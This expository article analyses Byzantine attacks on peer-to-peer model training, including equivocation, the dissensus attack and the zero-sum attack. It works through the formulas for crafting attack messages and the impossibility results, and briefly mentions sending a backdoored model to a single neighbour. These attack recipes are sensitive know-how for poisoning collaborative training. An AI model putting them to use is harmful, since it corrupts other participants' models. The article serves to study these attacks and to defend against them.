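# Equivocation and dissensus attacks in peer-to-peer model training

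## Training without a server, and what an attacker inside it can do

In decentralized training, many machines train one machine-learning model together with no central computer in charge. Each machine (a *node*) keeps its own copy of the model and its own training data, and exchanges models only with its neighbours, the few nodes it has links to. More commonly, a server collects an update from every machine, combines the updates and sends the result back. *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) argues for removing the server because it can crash, an intruder can take it over, and it becomes a bottleneck as the number of machines grows. But the server is also the only place that receives every machine's messages. Without it, a dishonest node can send different models to different neighbours (equivocation), or send messages computed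 to keep the honest nodes' models from coming together (a dissensus attack).

Researchers now train language models this way. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 134 million parameters as 32 copies that swapped selected parameters with a changing set of neighbours. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join and leave freely, so the other machines in a large training run may belong to strangers. These participants exchanged compressed updates rather than whole models, so the run is not an example of the averaging described next.

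### One round

A node begins a round with a gradient step on its own data: it works out which small change to the model's parameters would reduce the error on a batch of examples, and makes that change. It then sends the changed model to its neighbours, receives theirs, and replaces its own model by a weighted average of all of them. With x_i for the model of node i, g_i for its gradient and α for the learning rate (the size of the step), the round is

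y_i = x_i − α g_i

x_i ← Σ_j w_ij y_j

The averaging step on its own, x_i ← Σ_j w_ij x_j, is *gossip averaging*. The *mixing weight* w_ij is the weight that node i gives to the model it receives from node j, and it is zero if the two nodes are not linked. Node i also gives its own model a weight, w_ii, and each node's weights sum to 1. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, also require any two honest nodes to give each other the same weight, so gossip among honest nodes leaves their average unchanged.

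A real model is a list of millions of numbers, but averaging treats each number separately, so one number per node is enough to show what happens. One test by He and colleagues uses four honest nodes, two holding 0 and two holding 200. Suppose the nodes form a line, 1–2–3–4, where nodes 1 and 2 hold 0, nodes 3 and 4 hold 200, and every link has weight 1/4. The end nodes then give their own number a weight of 3/4, and the middle nodes give theirs 1/2. Node 2 computes ½·0 + ¼·0 + ¼·200 = 50, and node 3 computes 150 in the same way. Nodes 1 and 4 don't change in this first round, because their only neighbour held the same number.

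| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 10,000 |
| After one round | 0 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 6,250 |
| After two rounds | 12.5 | 62.5 | 137.5 | 187.5 | 4,531 |

The last column is the *consensus distance*, the average squared distance of the honest models from their own mean x̄:

(1/n) Σ_i ‖x_i − x̄‖²

where n is the number of honest nodes. Here the mean is 100 throughout. If the nodes went on gossiping and did nothing else, all four would approach 100 and the consensus distance would approach zero. In training they never quite get there, since each round's gradient steps push the models apart again.

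### How fast the models come together

The *spectral gap*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly one gossip round shrinks the disagreement among honest nodes. Write W for the table of mixing weights among them. He and colleagues define γ through the inequality

‖Wx − x̄‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖x − x̄‖

so the consensus distance, being a square, falls to at most (1 − γ)² of its old value. A gap of 1 means full agreement after one round. A gap of 0 means that the honest network is in two pieces (or more) with no link between them.

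γ is computed from the eigenvalues of W. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which W scales a particular pattern of values across the nodes without changing the pattern's shape. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all nodes hold the same number. The others describe how disagreement decays, and γ depends on the slowest decay. *Differential Privacy of Decentralized Learning* (2025) gives the formula as γ = 1 − max(|λ2|, |λn|), where λ2 is the second-largest eigenvalue and λn the smallest. For the line of four nodes, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.854, 0.5 and 0.146, so γ = 0.146, and each round must reduce the consensus distance to 73% of its previous value or less. The two rounds in the table reduced it to 62.5% and then to 72.5%.

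The other quantity comes from the *Laplacian* of the honest network, a matrix L with −w_ij in the place for each pair of nodes and, on the diagonal, the sum of each node's link weights. Its smallest eigenvalue is 0. For a connected network the next one, µ2, is positive, and this is the *algebraic connectivity*. An equivalent formula makes its meaning plainer:

µ2 = the minimum, over all x with mean zero, of Σ_links w_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ_i x_i²

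If a network consists of two halves with little weight between them, µ2 must be small, because when one half has the value +1 and the other −1, only the links between the halves contribute to the numerator. On the line of four, cutting the weight of the middle link from 0.25 to 0.025 lowers µ2 from 0.146 to 0.024, and node 2 moves to 5 instead of 50 in the first round. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) note in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that in a fully connected network with equal weights, µ2 equals the link weight times the number of honest nodes. If all four nodes are linked to one another with weight 1/4, µ2 is therefore 1, and every node reaches 100 in a single round.

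Confusingly, papers in this field use the name "spectral gap" for two different expressions. Gaucher and colleagues define it as µ2/µmax, where µmax is the largest eigenvalue of the honest Laplacian. They also write gossip with a step size η:

x_i ← x_i − η Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)

In matrix form this is W = I − ηL, with I for the identity matrix, the same construction as in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024). Each eigenvalue µ of L therefore turns into an eigenvalue 1 − ηµ of W. Now set η = 1/µmax. The eigenvalue 0 of L becomes 1, µmax becomes 0, and everything else lands in between, with µ2 giving the largest of the rest, 1 − µ2/µmax. None of them is negative, so the absolute values make no difference, and the first definition yields

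γ = 1 − (1 − µ2/µmax) = µ2/µmax

The two definitions agree at that step size but generally not at others. The table above uses η = 1, where the contraction per round gives a gap of 0.146, whereas µ2/µmax for the same line is 0.146/0.854 = 0.172. The gossip would match the second figure if η were raised to about 1.17.

### Why the models have to agree

How much this matters for the finished model depends on the data. When all nodes draw on the same kind of data, each node can learn most of what there is to learn on its own, and Cagnasso and colleagues cite work in which the spectral gap failed to predict training quality in that case. With *heterogeneous data*, which differ in kind from node to node, training pushes the honest models in different directions. One measure of this, used by He and colleagues, is how far the nodes' gradients differ at the same model. They assume that the average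 of ‖∇f_j(x) − ∇f(x)‖² over honest nodes is at most some number ζ², where f_j is the error on node j's data and f is the average error over all honest nodes.

One experiment with handwritten digits used a dumbbell network, two groups of ten fully connected nodes with a single link between the groups. The first group had the digits 0 to 4 and the second had 5 to 9. Even with no attackers, when the aggregation rules discarded what came over the single link, the first group's averaged model got stuck at 50% accuracy, about what one would expect of a model that has learned only half the digits.

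Poor agreement apparently doesn't always mean that the knowledge is lost. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on 32 nodes with very heterogeneous data, where each node contacted one random other node per round with probability 0.2. When tested on all the nodes' data, the individual models did about as badly as models trained in isolation, but averaging all 32 models once at the end raised accuracy sharply. In a related run with no exchange during training, the averaged model scored close to zero, so the sparse gossip had helped. This is encouraging for honest networks with slow links, but it is less help against an attacker, because a plain average over all nodes includes the dishonest ones.

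Peers can train good models without agreeing fully. *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning* (2021) identifies a critical consensus distance and adapts the number of gossip steps to a target distance. Some uses require closer agreement. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) considers machines that act jointly, such as sensors that must classify the same target. If their models differ, they may classify it differently, and the mission can fail even though each model has an acceptable average test score.

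### The attacker

A *Byzantine node* is one that may send anything. The name comes from the Byzantine generals problem, in which a group must reach agreement even though some members are traitors. In the threat model of He and colleagues, Byzantine nodes collude and know the training algorithm, the data and the current models of all honest nodes. They cannot change an honest node's state or alter a message between two honest neighbours. Honest nodes follow the protocol but don't know which of their neighbours are honest. All nodes train in synchronized rounds. The honest nodes must still form a connected network when the Byzantine nodes are removed, because otherwise some honest nodes would have no reliable way to exchange messages with each other.

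Assuming that the attacker has total knowledge is pessimistic, since few real attackers would, but it means that a guarantee under this model doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. The assumption of synchronous rounds is too optimistic. Li and colleagues regard it as often unrealistic because links are unreliable and machines run at different speeds.

Plain gossip has no defense against such a node. Suppose one is attached to node 2 of the line, again with weight 1/4, which node 2 takes out of its own share. The attacker can shift node 2 by 10 in the next round by adding 40 to the number it sends. It can also shift node 3 by 10, one round later and without a direct link, by adding 160, because a quarter of that reaches node 2 and a quarter of that quarter reaches node 3. Guo and colleagues prove that under equal-weight averaging, a single Byzantine node can move any honest node by any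 amount if it scales up its message for each step along the path.

The attacker's strength at an honest node i is its *Byzantine weight*,

b_i = Σ w_ij, summed over the Byzantine neighbours j of node i

Let b_i be the total weight that node i gives its Byzantine neighbours (some papers write δ_i). In the example, b_2 is 1/4 and the other nodes have 0. To compute the spectral gap of the honest network, He and colleagues add b_i back to the node's own weight w_ii, as if the Byzantine links weren't there, so the figures for the line of four still hold.

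They also argue that the weight of Byzantine nodes' links matters and their share of the network is irrelevant, because a Byzantine node can send a different message along each link. If one node in 100 is Byzantine and is linked to all 99 others at weight 1/4, it controls a quarter of every honest node's average. Conversely, 30 Byzantine nodes whose only link to the honest nodes has weight 0.05 can do little directly, and only to one node. Attackers can also concentrate around a single victim. A node with three neighbours at weight 1/4 each has b_i = 1/2 if two of them are Byzantine, and Li and colleagues warn that an adversary may control most of a victim's neighbours with only a small fraction of the whole network.

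The attacker can also influence the weights. Metropolis–Hastings weights, a common choice, are w_ij = 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1), where d_i and d_j are the numbers of neighbours that the two nodes report. A Byzantine node with 99 neighbours can claim to have one in order to raise its weight. He et al. point out that this gain is limited, because the weight can never exceed 1/(d_i + 1), which is 1/4 at an honest node i with three neighbours.

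### What the server was preventing

When training uses a server, a dishonest machine can still send a poisoned update. If the server takes a plain average, one such update can move the result anywhere, so researchers developed robust aggregation rules, such as the median, to replace the average. But the attacker can't send different versions of its update to different recipients, because each machine sends one message per round, and only to the server. Nor can it keep the honest machines' models different, because the server returns the same model to all of them and they all start the next round from it, even when it is a bad one.

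Gossip provides neither safeguard, and it also gives the attacker more time. Gaucher and colleagues observe that a server can bring the consensus distance to zero in one step, while nodes on a sparse network need many gossip rounds to bring it near zero. Byzantine nodes send messages in every round, so the error they add to the honest models' average can build up. The honest models may end up close to one another but far from the average they started with.

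## Sending different models to different neighbours (equivocation)

Gossip requires each node to send the same model to all its neighbours, but the links do not enforce this. On the internet, each link carries its own messages, so a neighbour does not see what the node sent to the others. A node *equivocates* if it sends different messages to different nodes in the same round when the protocol requires one message for all.

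A node that trains on wrong labels and sends the resulting model to all five of its neighbours is poisoning the training, but it isn't equivocating. If it sends a sound model to four of them and a corrupted one to the fifth, it is. (Sending out two different sound models would also count, although it might do little harm.)

Wu, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *When Distributed Consensus Meets Wireless Connected Autonomous Systems*, describe four vehicles that share distance readings to locate one of them. In their example, one sensor is faulty and the readings fit two positions on the road. If the faulty sensor sends every vehicle the same wrong reading, they all face the same ambiguity and can decide to gather more data. If it sends them different readings, some settle on one position and some on the other, which could cause an accident.

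Some authors use separate words for these behaviours. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) call a node *malicious* if it departs from the agreed rule for computing its value but sends the same value to all its neighbours. That value can be complete garbage. Every malicious node is also *Byzantine*, but a Byzantine node may send different values to different neighbours. Which assumption is reasonable depends on the hardware. Nodes that share a radio channel all hear the same transmission, while nodes with separate links may receive different values.

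### Three nodes and a median

Honest node A holds 0, honest node C holds 10, and node B is Byzantine. All three are linked to one another. In each round, A and C each replace their number with the median of their own number, the other honest node's number, and whatever B sent them.

B sends 0 to A and 10 to C. A takes the median of 0, 10 and 0, which is 0. C takes the median of 10, 0 and 10, which is 10. Neither value changes, and B can repeat this in every later round to keep the consensus distance at 25.

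Now suppose B has to send the same value v to both A and C. Each then takes the median of 0, 10 and v, so they agree after one round whatever v is. They both get 4 if v is 4, 10 if v is 1,000, and 0 if v is −1,000. With a plain average they would also agree after one round, but on (10 + v)/3, which B can set to any value by choosing v. The median keeps the agreed value between 0 and 10. If B can equivocate, the median still keeps A and C in that range but no longer brings them to agreement.

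A filter that looks for strange values won't catch B, because each number B sends is one that an honest node holds.

The same attack works on whole models if A and C take the median of each parameter separately. B sends each of them its own model back. For every parameter, two of A's three values are then identical, so the median returns A's model unchanged. The same happens at C, so each node learns only from its own gradient steps while appearing to take part in a three-node run. If A has only pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and C has only 5 to 9, neither model learns the other's digits.

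However, B can maintain the existing disagreement between the two nodes but cannot increase it, so any growth has to come from their gradient steps. If both nodes draw on the same kind of data, training alone harms their models much less.

### No other rule does better

Replacing the median with a different rule, or letting the nodes exchange messages for many rounds before they decide, does not solve the problem. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a short argument that covers every possible rule.

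Suppose that someone offers a program for three nodes and promises that it tolerates one Byzantine node, whichever one that is. The promise has two parts. If the two honest nodes start with different numbers, they finish closer together than they started. And they finish within the range of the honest starting numbers, so two honest nodes that both start with 0 must both finish with 0. (Without the second part the task is trivial, because every node could simply output 7.)

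To refute the promise, take two copies of each node and wire them in a ring of six:

A – B – C – A′ – B′ – C′ – back to A

Every copy runs the program correctly. A, B and C start with 0, and A′, B′ and C′ start with 10. Each copy has the neighbours its program is written for. C, for example, is between a copy of B and a copy of A. The ring is only needed for the proof, but one could build and run it, and each copy would output something.

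Each pair of neighbouring copies in the ring can be compared with the same two nodes in the real network of three. In the ring, B and C receive outside messages only from A, which talks to B, and from A′, which talks to C. In the real network, a Byzantine A could simulate the other four copies and send B and C exactly those messages. B and C cannot tell the two situations apart, so they must output the same numbers in both. The promise requires both to output 0 in the real network, so they must both output 0 in the ring as well.

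| Pair in the ring | Starting numbers | Byzantine node in the matching real network | What the promise requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0 and 0 | A | both finish with 0 |
| A′ and B′ | 10 and 10 | C | both finish with 10 |
| C and A′ | 0 and 10 | B | they finish less than 10 apart |

The three rows contradict one another because C finishes with 0 and A′ with 10, so no program can keep the promise.

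In the last row, the Byzantine node B behaves towards C as a node that started with 0 and towards A′ as a node that started with 10, which is the same attack as the one on the median. Every row depends on equivocation, because the Byzantine node has to behave as one copy of itself towards one neighbour and as a different copy towards the other.

Larger networks reduce to the case of three nodes. Let n be the number of nodes and f the number of Byzantine ones. If n ≤ 3f, we can divide the nodes into three groups of at most f, treat each group as a single node, and let the attacker control one group. Agreement therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1. For example, tolerating three Byzantine nodes takes at least ten nodes in total, and ten are enough if the network between them is good enough.

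The argument still works if training lets honest models finish somewhat outside the range of their starting values, though more slack requires a longer ring. Suppose the program only guarantees that honest nodes starting at most 10 apart finish at most 9 apart, and that they finish no more than 10 outside the range of their starting numbers. Take a ring of 42 copies in the repeating order A, B, C, with starting numbers 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 410. The guarantee doesn't cover the link that closes the ring, where 410 sits next to 0. The copy that starts with 0 has a neighbour that starts with 10, so it can finish no higher than 20. By the same reasoning, the copy that starts with 410 can finish no lower than 390, so the two must finish at least 370 apart. But they are joined by 41 steps of at most 9 each, which allows a gap of at most 369, so the program can't meet both conditions.

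Synchronized rounds don't help either, because all the copies can run in step. Signatures do help. To produce the last row of the table, B must simulate a copy of A that started with 0, although the real A in that row started with 10. If honest nodes signed their messages and passed them on, B would have to forge A's signature. A link that only authenticates the sender is weaker than a signature, because A knows that a message came from B but can't prove it to C. Signatures don't remove the one-third limit in every setting. Li and colleagues use them to expose conflicting messages but still need n ≥ 3f + 1, because they allow messages to arrive arbitrarily late.

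The result rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that every attack succeeds. A program can still do well on most starting numbers, or against an attacker who doesn't know what the honest nodes hold. However, any claim that a training method always brings honest models together when a third of the nodes are Byzantine and there are no signatures is wrong.

### What the ability to equivocate costs

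If every neighbour receives the same transmission, a network can tolerate the same number of Byzantine nodes with fewer honest nodes and fewer links. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya, 2019) works out exactly how many of each are needed. In the problem it studies, each node starts with 0 or 1, and all honest nodes must finish with the same value, which must be one that an honest node started with. The nodes communicate in synchronized rounds, and each knows the layout of the network.

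With separate links, two conditions were already known to be necessary and sufficient: n ≥ 3f + 1, and a *vertex connectivity* of at least 2f + 1. Vertex connectivity is the number of nodes one has to remove to cut the network in two. Under *local broadcast*, where all of a node's neighbours receive whatever it sends, the connectivity need only be ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1 (with 3f/2 rounded down), and each node needs at least 2f neighbours. A fully connected network of 2f + 1 nodes satisfies both of these conditions.

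| Byzantine nodes | Fewest nodes, separate links | Fewest nodes, local broadcast | Connectivity, separate links | Connectivity, local broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 31 | 21 | 21 | 16 |

So the share of Byzantine nodes that a network can survive rises from just under a third to just under a half.

The gain in connectivity comes from nodes overhearing their neighbours' messages. Khan and colleagues illustrate this with five nodes in a ring, 1–2–3–4–5–1, one of which may be Byzantine. Node 1 sends a message to node 4 along both routes, 1–2–3–4 and 1–5–4. If node 3 is Byzantine and alters the message, node 4 receives two conflicting versions and can't tell which is right. Under local broadcast, unlike with separate links, node 2 also hears what node 3 sends to node 4 and can report it to node 1. Node 1 can't tell whether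 node 3 altered the message or node 2 is lying, but one of them must be Byzantine. Since there is only one Byzantine node, node 5 must be honest, and node 1 can from then on trust whatever reaches it from node 4 through node 5.

They also consider a mixed case, in which t of the f Byzantine nodes can equivocate and the rest can only broadcast. The connectivity must then be at least ⌊3(f − t)/2⌋ + 2t + 1. If t is above zero, every set of up to t nodes must also have at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside the set. For a fully connected network, these conditions reduce to n ≥ 2f + t + 1, so for a fixed f, each additional equivocator requires one more honest node. With ten Byzantine nodes, 21 nodes are enough if none of them can equivocate, 22 if one can, and 31 if all can.

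*Byzantine Consensus in Directed Hypergraphs* (2021) later gave a single condition that covers separate links, local broadcast and channels that reach only some of a node's neighbours.

These figures don't transfer directly to training, because models are long lists of real numbers rather than single bits, and training can work with approximate agreement. The algorithm that Khan and colleagues use to prove their weakest sufficient condition is also impractical, since it runs one phase for every set of nodes that might be Byzantine, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with f. They also have a fast algorithm for networks with connectivity 2f. The comparison still isolates the effect of equivocation, because nothing else about the attacker changes between the two settings. Machines that train over the internet have separate links, so they face the table's stricter requirements unless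 they add a protocol such as reliable broadcast, which ensures that either all honest nodes accept the same message from a sender or none accepts any.

### Inside a training run

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) explicitly includes equivocation in its threat model. The adversary can send different messages to different nodes, and it knows about as much as the one He and colleagues assume. It can't pose as another node, because receivers can check who sent a message.

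The adversary can also delay messages, though not forever. An honest node in this setting waits for a set number of messages and then moves on, so later messages have no effect in that round. By choosing which messages to delay, the adversary can influence which honest models each node averages. Two honest nodes may therefore combine different sets of models even in a round in which no Byzantine node equivocates.

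An attacker that sends different models to different neighbours can choose which nodes to harm, whereas a poisoned update sent to a server harms everybody. Li and colleagues describe equivocation as a way to create performance gaps across the network: some nodes receive helpful models and improve, while others receive harmful ones. An attacker could also send one neighbour a *backdoored* model, which behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and send everyone else a clean one.

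The attacker can also tailor each message to its recipient. Suppose that some honest nodes see neighbours' values between 0 and 20, others see values between 80 and 100, and each node discards anything outside the range it sees. No single value passes both filters, but an equivocator can send 0 to the low group and 100 to the high group. Both groups accept these values, which pull them further apart. Separate ranges like these are most likely when the nodes' data is heterogeneous.

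Victims have little evidence of equivocation, because each receives one well-formed model per neighbour per round and the conflicting models are held by different nodes. Poor results don't prove an attack either. Li and colleagues trained ten nodes on clothing images with BALANCE, a method in which each node screens its neighbours' models. With very uneven data and no Byzantine nodes, accuracy ranged from 47% at the worst node to 74% at the best.

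Nodes can try to detect equivocation by comparing what they received, but their reports may be false. If A reports that B sent 0 and C reports that B sent 10, a fourth node can't tell whether B equivocated or whether A or C is lying to incriminate B. Signed messages would solve this, because two conflicting messages with B's signature prove that B equivocated. But this proof assumes that an honest sender's message arrives identically everywhere. *FedSharp* (2026) models nodes that broadcast over noisy wireless channels, where every receiver gets a slightly different copy of the same model. Requiring exact equality would then flag every honest node, and a looser check would let an attacker send slightly different models undetected.

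### Few experiments test equivocation alone

Recent experiments say much less about equivocation than the threat models do. The clearest exception is by Li and colleagues, who ran it as a separate attack. Ten nodes trained a small image classifier on the clothing images for ten rounds, and the Byzantine nodes proposed arbitrarily different updates to different nodes. Accuracy came close to that of server-based training, both with their full system, DFL-C, and with a version that lacked its trust scores. They repeated the attack with a larger classifier on colour photographs, feeding each node another hundredth of its data in every round, and DFL-C again kept pace with the server. (The final accuracies that they tabulate are for another attack, label flipping, where Byzantine nodes train on deliberately wrong labels.)

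Both versions of the system first run a protocol that gives all honest nodes the same set of updates and excludes conflicting ones. The runs are good evidence that such a protocol works with ten nodes, but they don't show how much damage equivocation would have done to ordinary gossip. Sending arbitrarily different updates is also a fairly crude form of equivocation compared with sending each victim its own model back.

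*Brave* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes equivocation in its threat model but does not test it. Byzantine nodes may send different models to different participants, so the protocol makes each node commit to its model at the start of a round. The experiments cover only poisoning, through flipped labels, flipped signs and random noise. With two Byzantine nodes out of ten, flipped signs cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 97% to 11% in unprotected training, and the protocol brought it back to 97%.

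*FedSharp* restricts its Byzantine nodes to two kinds of message: a random model, or the honest average with a large shift in one parameter. *PoCQ* (2026) evaluates five ways of corrupting an update, plus two behaviours aimed at its consensus layer. One of the five, Min-Max, moves the update as far as possible while keeping it no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Min-Max is a sophisticated way to get past a filter, but an attacker can use it while sending every neighbour the same update.

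Running the same poisoning attack twice on the same network would measure the harm from equivocation itself. In one run, each Byzantine node would have to send the same model to all its neighbours, and in the other it could send each neighbour a different one. The differences in accuracy and consensus distance between the runs would be the practical counterpart of the gap between local broadcast and separate links. Neither Li and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report this comparison.

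## Cancelling the pull towards agreement (the dissensus attack)

In every round of gossip, a node's honest neighbours pull its model towards theirs. A Byzantine neighbour can work out exactly which model it has to send to cancel that pull. He and colleagues introduced this as the *dissensus attack*. They started from inner product manipulation, an attack on server-based training in which all dishonest machines send the average honest gradient multiplied by a negative number. It doesn't carry over directly, because gossiping nodes exchange models rather than gradients and have no common average to reverse. The dissensus attack reverses a local average instead, a different one at each victim. (The idea also owes something to their proof that no method can protect certain badly connected networks.)

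### Computing the message

A node's mixing weights sum to 1, so a gossip round adds a weighted sum of differences to the node's own model:

x_i ← x_i + Σ_k w_ik (x_k − x_i) + Σ_j w_ij (x_j − x_i)

Here k runs over the honest neighbours of node i, and j over the Byzantine ones. Write p_i for the honest part, Σ_k w_ik (x_k − x_i). This is the pull, the step that node i would take if only its honest neighbours influenced it. In the dissensus attack, each Byzantine neighbour of node i sends

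x_j = x_i − ε p_i / b_i

where b_i is the Byzantine weight at node i and ε is a positive number that the attacker chooses. The weights of the Byzantine messages add up to b_i, so dividing by b_i ensures that together they contribute −ε p_i, however small b_i is. The round becomes

x_i ← x_i + (1 − ε) p_i

In training, x_i and x_k stand for the models after the round's gradient step.

Suppose node i holds 0, its two honest neighbours hold 3 and 6, and it has one Byzantine neighbour. All four weights, including the one node i gives itself, are ¼. The pull is ¼·3 + ¼·6 = 2.25.

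| ε | The attacker sends | Node i moves from 0 to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | −4.5 | 1.125 |
| 1 | −9 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −13.5 | −1.125 |

He and colleagues give two different versions of the formula. The version in their main text divides by the Byzantine weight, as above, while the one in their appendix divides by the total weight of the honest neighbours. The appendix version is almost certainly a misprint, because it contradicts their proof that node i stays where it is at ε = 1. In the example, it would make the attacker send −4.5, and node i would move to 1.125.

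The message differs from the victim's own model by ε‖p_i‖/b_i, so an attacker with little weight has to send extreme values. Colluding attackers can send less extreme ones. If node i had two Byzantine neighbours and all five weights were 1/5, each attacker would need to send only −4.5 to hold the node at 0.

When each node holds a single number, the attacker can only push it up or down, but a model has millions of parameters, so the attacker must choose among a vast number of directions. Gaucher and colleagues show why the direction opposite to the pull is a natural choice. They measure disagreement as the sum of w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² over all links between honest nodes. The small push at each node that would increase this sum most by the next round is along −p_i. In the example, the two honest links of node i contribute ¼·3² + ¼·6² = 11.25 to the sum. Moving node i to −1 raises this contribution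 to 16.25, and moving it to 1 lowers it to 7.25.

### Below, at and above 1

When ε is below 1, the honest models still converge, but more slowly. At ε = 1, node i doesn't move, so it trains on its own data alone. Above 1, it moves away from its honest neighbours, which leaves its model worse than if it had never joined the network.

Gossip with step size η is the update x ← x − ηLx, where L is the Laplacian of the honest network. If every honest node has a Byzantine neighbour and the attackers use the same ε everywhere, the attack multiplies η by 1 − ε. The step size is then zero at ε = 1 and negative above that. The next table uses the line of four nodes holding 0, 0, 200 and 200, with a Byzantine neighbour of weight 1/4 added to each.

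| ε | Consensus distance at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 6,250 | 4,531 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 7,813 | 6,455 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 12,813 | 17,393 |

When ε is above 1, disagreement compounds each round, and some patterns grow much faster than others. At ε = 1.5, a zigzag, in which each node differs from the next, grows by 43% per round, while the pattern that separates one end of the line from the other grows by only 7%. So the attack is most effective at creating local differences, which honest gossip would remove fastest if the attack stopped. Gaucher and colleagues call the attack short-sighted because it maximises disagreement only one round ahead, and they designed the spectral attack to account for later rounds.

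An attacker that reaches only some of the honest nodes can make them agree on the wrong value instead of preventing agreement. Suppose node 2 is the only node on the line with a Byzantine neighbour, and ε = 1. Node 2 stays at 0 in every round, but node 3 continues to average with it and moves to 150, then lower, and node 4 follows. If the nodes only gossip, all four eventually agree on 0 instead of 100, because node 2 influences its neighbours but never responds to them. To keep the two halves of the line apart, the attackers must freeze both node 2 and node 3. He and colleagues point out that attackers who can choose their victims may either spread out over the network or concentrate on the links that keep it connected.

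The damage a given ε does also depends on the aggregation rule. With plain averaging, ε = 0 means that the attacker sends node i its own model back, which doesn't change the pull from honest nodes. In the earlier example of three nodes and a median, the same message froze the victim completely. Researchers therefore adjust the attack's strength to the defense. He and colleagues used ε = 0.05 in a test where nodes only had to agree on a number, and 1.5 in training runs. Gaucher and colleagues search for the most damaging scale separately at each honest node. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* keeps the attack just below the threshold at which a trimming rule would discard it. Against clipping, which shortens long vectors anyway, the paper makes the message arbitrarily large.

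### Does the attack fail on a fully connected network?

He and colleagues summarise the attack's effect in a two-part proposition. Part (i) is that with ε = 1, gossip at node i is equivalent to no communication. This follows from the formula because 1 − ε is then zero, and it holds on any network where node i has at least one Byzantine neighbour. Part (ii) is that on a fully connected network, gossip averaging recovers the correct consensus despite the attack.

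These two claims can't both be right as stated. We can see this by making the earlier example's network fully connected, with the neighbours that hold 3 and 6 linked to each other and to the same Byzantine node, and every weight still at 1/4.

| Honest node holds | Pull | Attacker sends (ε = 1) | Result | Attacker sends (ε = 1.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | −9 | 0 | −13.5 | −1.125 |
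| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | −2.25 | 15 | 6 | 19.5 | 7.125 |

With ε = 1 no honest node moves, and with ε = 1.5 the consensus distance rises from 6 to 11.3 in one round. The honest average stays at 3 in both cases, and the proof of part (ii) seems to establish only that this average doesn't change, which can be true however much the nodes disagree. He and colleagues add up the disturbances at all honest nodes and find that they cancel, because w_ij = w_ji and the pull of node j on node i is the exact opposite of the pull of node i on node j. The disturbances cancel on any network, fully connected or not, in which every honest node is under attack with the same ε.

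The proof by He and colleagues treats gossip on a fully connected network as one ordinary average over all nodes. They are right that the attack has no effect when a server computes that average. If the server received 0, 3 and 6 from the honest nodes, and 3 as the average of the attacker's three messages, it would compute 3 and send that to everyone. On a fully connected network with separate links, though, the attacker can send −9 along one link and 15 along another, so the three nodes compute different averages. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* includes the dissensus attack in experiments on a fully connected network of 20 nodes, which would make little sense if full connection alone defeated the attack.

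### The earlier zero-sum attack

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2020) uses an earlier, simpler attack with a similar aim. Each Byzantine neighbour of node i sends the negative sum of the honest neighbours' models, divided by the number of Byzantine neighbours, so that everything node i receives adds up to zero.

When node i holds 0 and its neighbours hold 3 and 6, this gives −9, the same as the dissensus attack with ε = 1. The two match only because node i holds 0. If we add 100 to every honest model, node i holds 100 and its neighbours hold 103 and 106. The dissensus attacker then sends 91, and node i stays at 100. The zero-sum attacker sends −209, and node i drops to 25.

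He and colleagues say the zero-sum attack is easier to detect mainly because its messages depend on how far the honest models are from zero, whereas dissensus messages depend only on how far those models are from one another. As honest models agree more closely, a dissensus message moves closer to the victim's own model, but a zero-sum message doesn't. The zero-sum formula also counts neighbours but ignores their mixing weights, so it suits a simple average rather than weighted gossip, and it has no ε to adjust.

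They also write that the zero-sum attack leaves a node to train alone. In the example, that would be true only if the node's model were at zero. Otherwise the model shrinks every round, here from 100 to 25 to 6.25. This destroys what the node has learned, which is worse than training alone.

Peng and colleagues tested the attack on 30 nodes, three of them Byzantine, with each pair of nodes linked with probability 0.7. The nodes trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits, which were distributed at random so that all nodes had similar data. Ordinary decentralized training failed. Two methods that screen out extreme values still worked, and so did the method Peng and colleagues proposed, in which a neighbour can move each parameter up or down only by a fixed amount, however far apart their values are. These methods lost only a little accuracy as the number of Byzantine nodes increased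 to as much as half of the network. This fits the argument that zero-sum messages are easy to screen out, although a dense network with similar data everywhere is about the most favourable setting for a filter.

Which attack of this kind came first depends on the definition. Gaucher and colleagues know of no attack designed for decentralized training before dissensus, while He and colleagues name the zero-sum attack as an earlier one that exploits the network's layout.

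### When the attack requires equivocation

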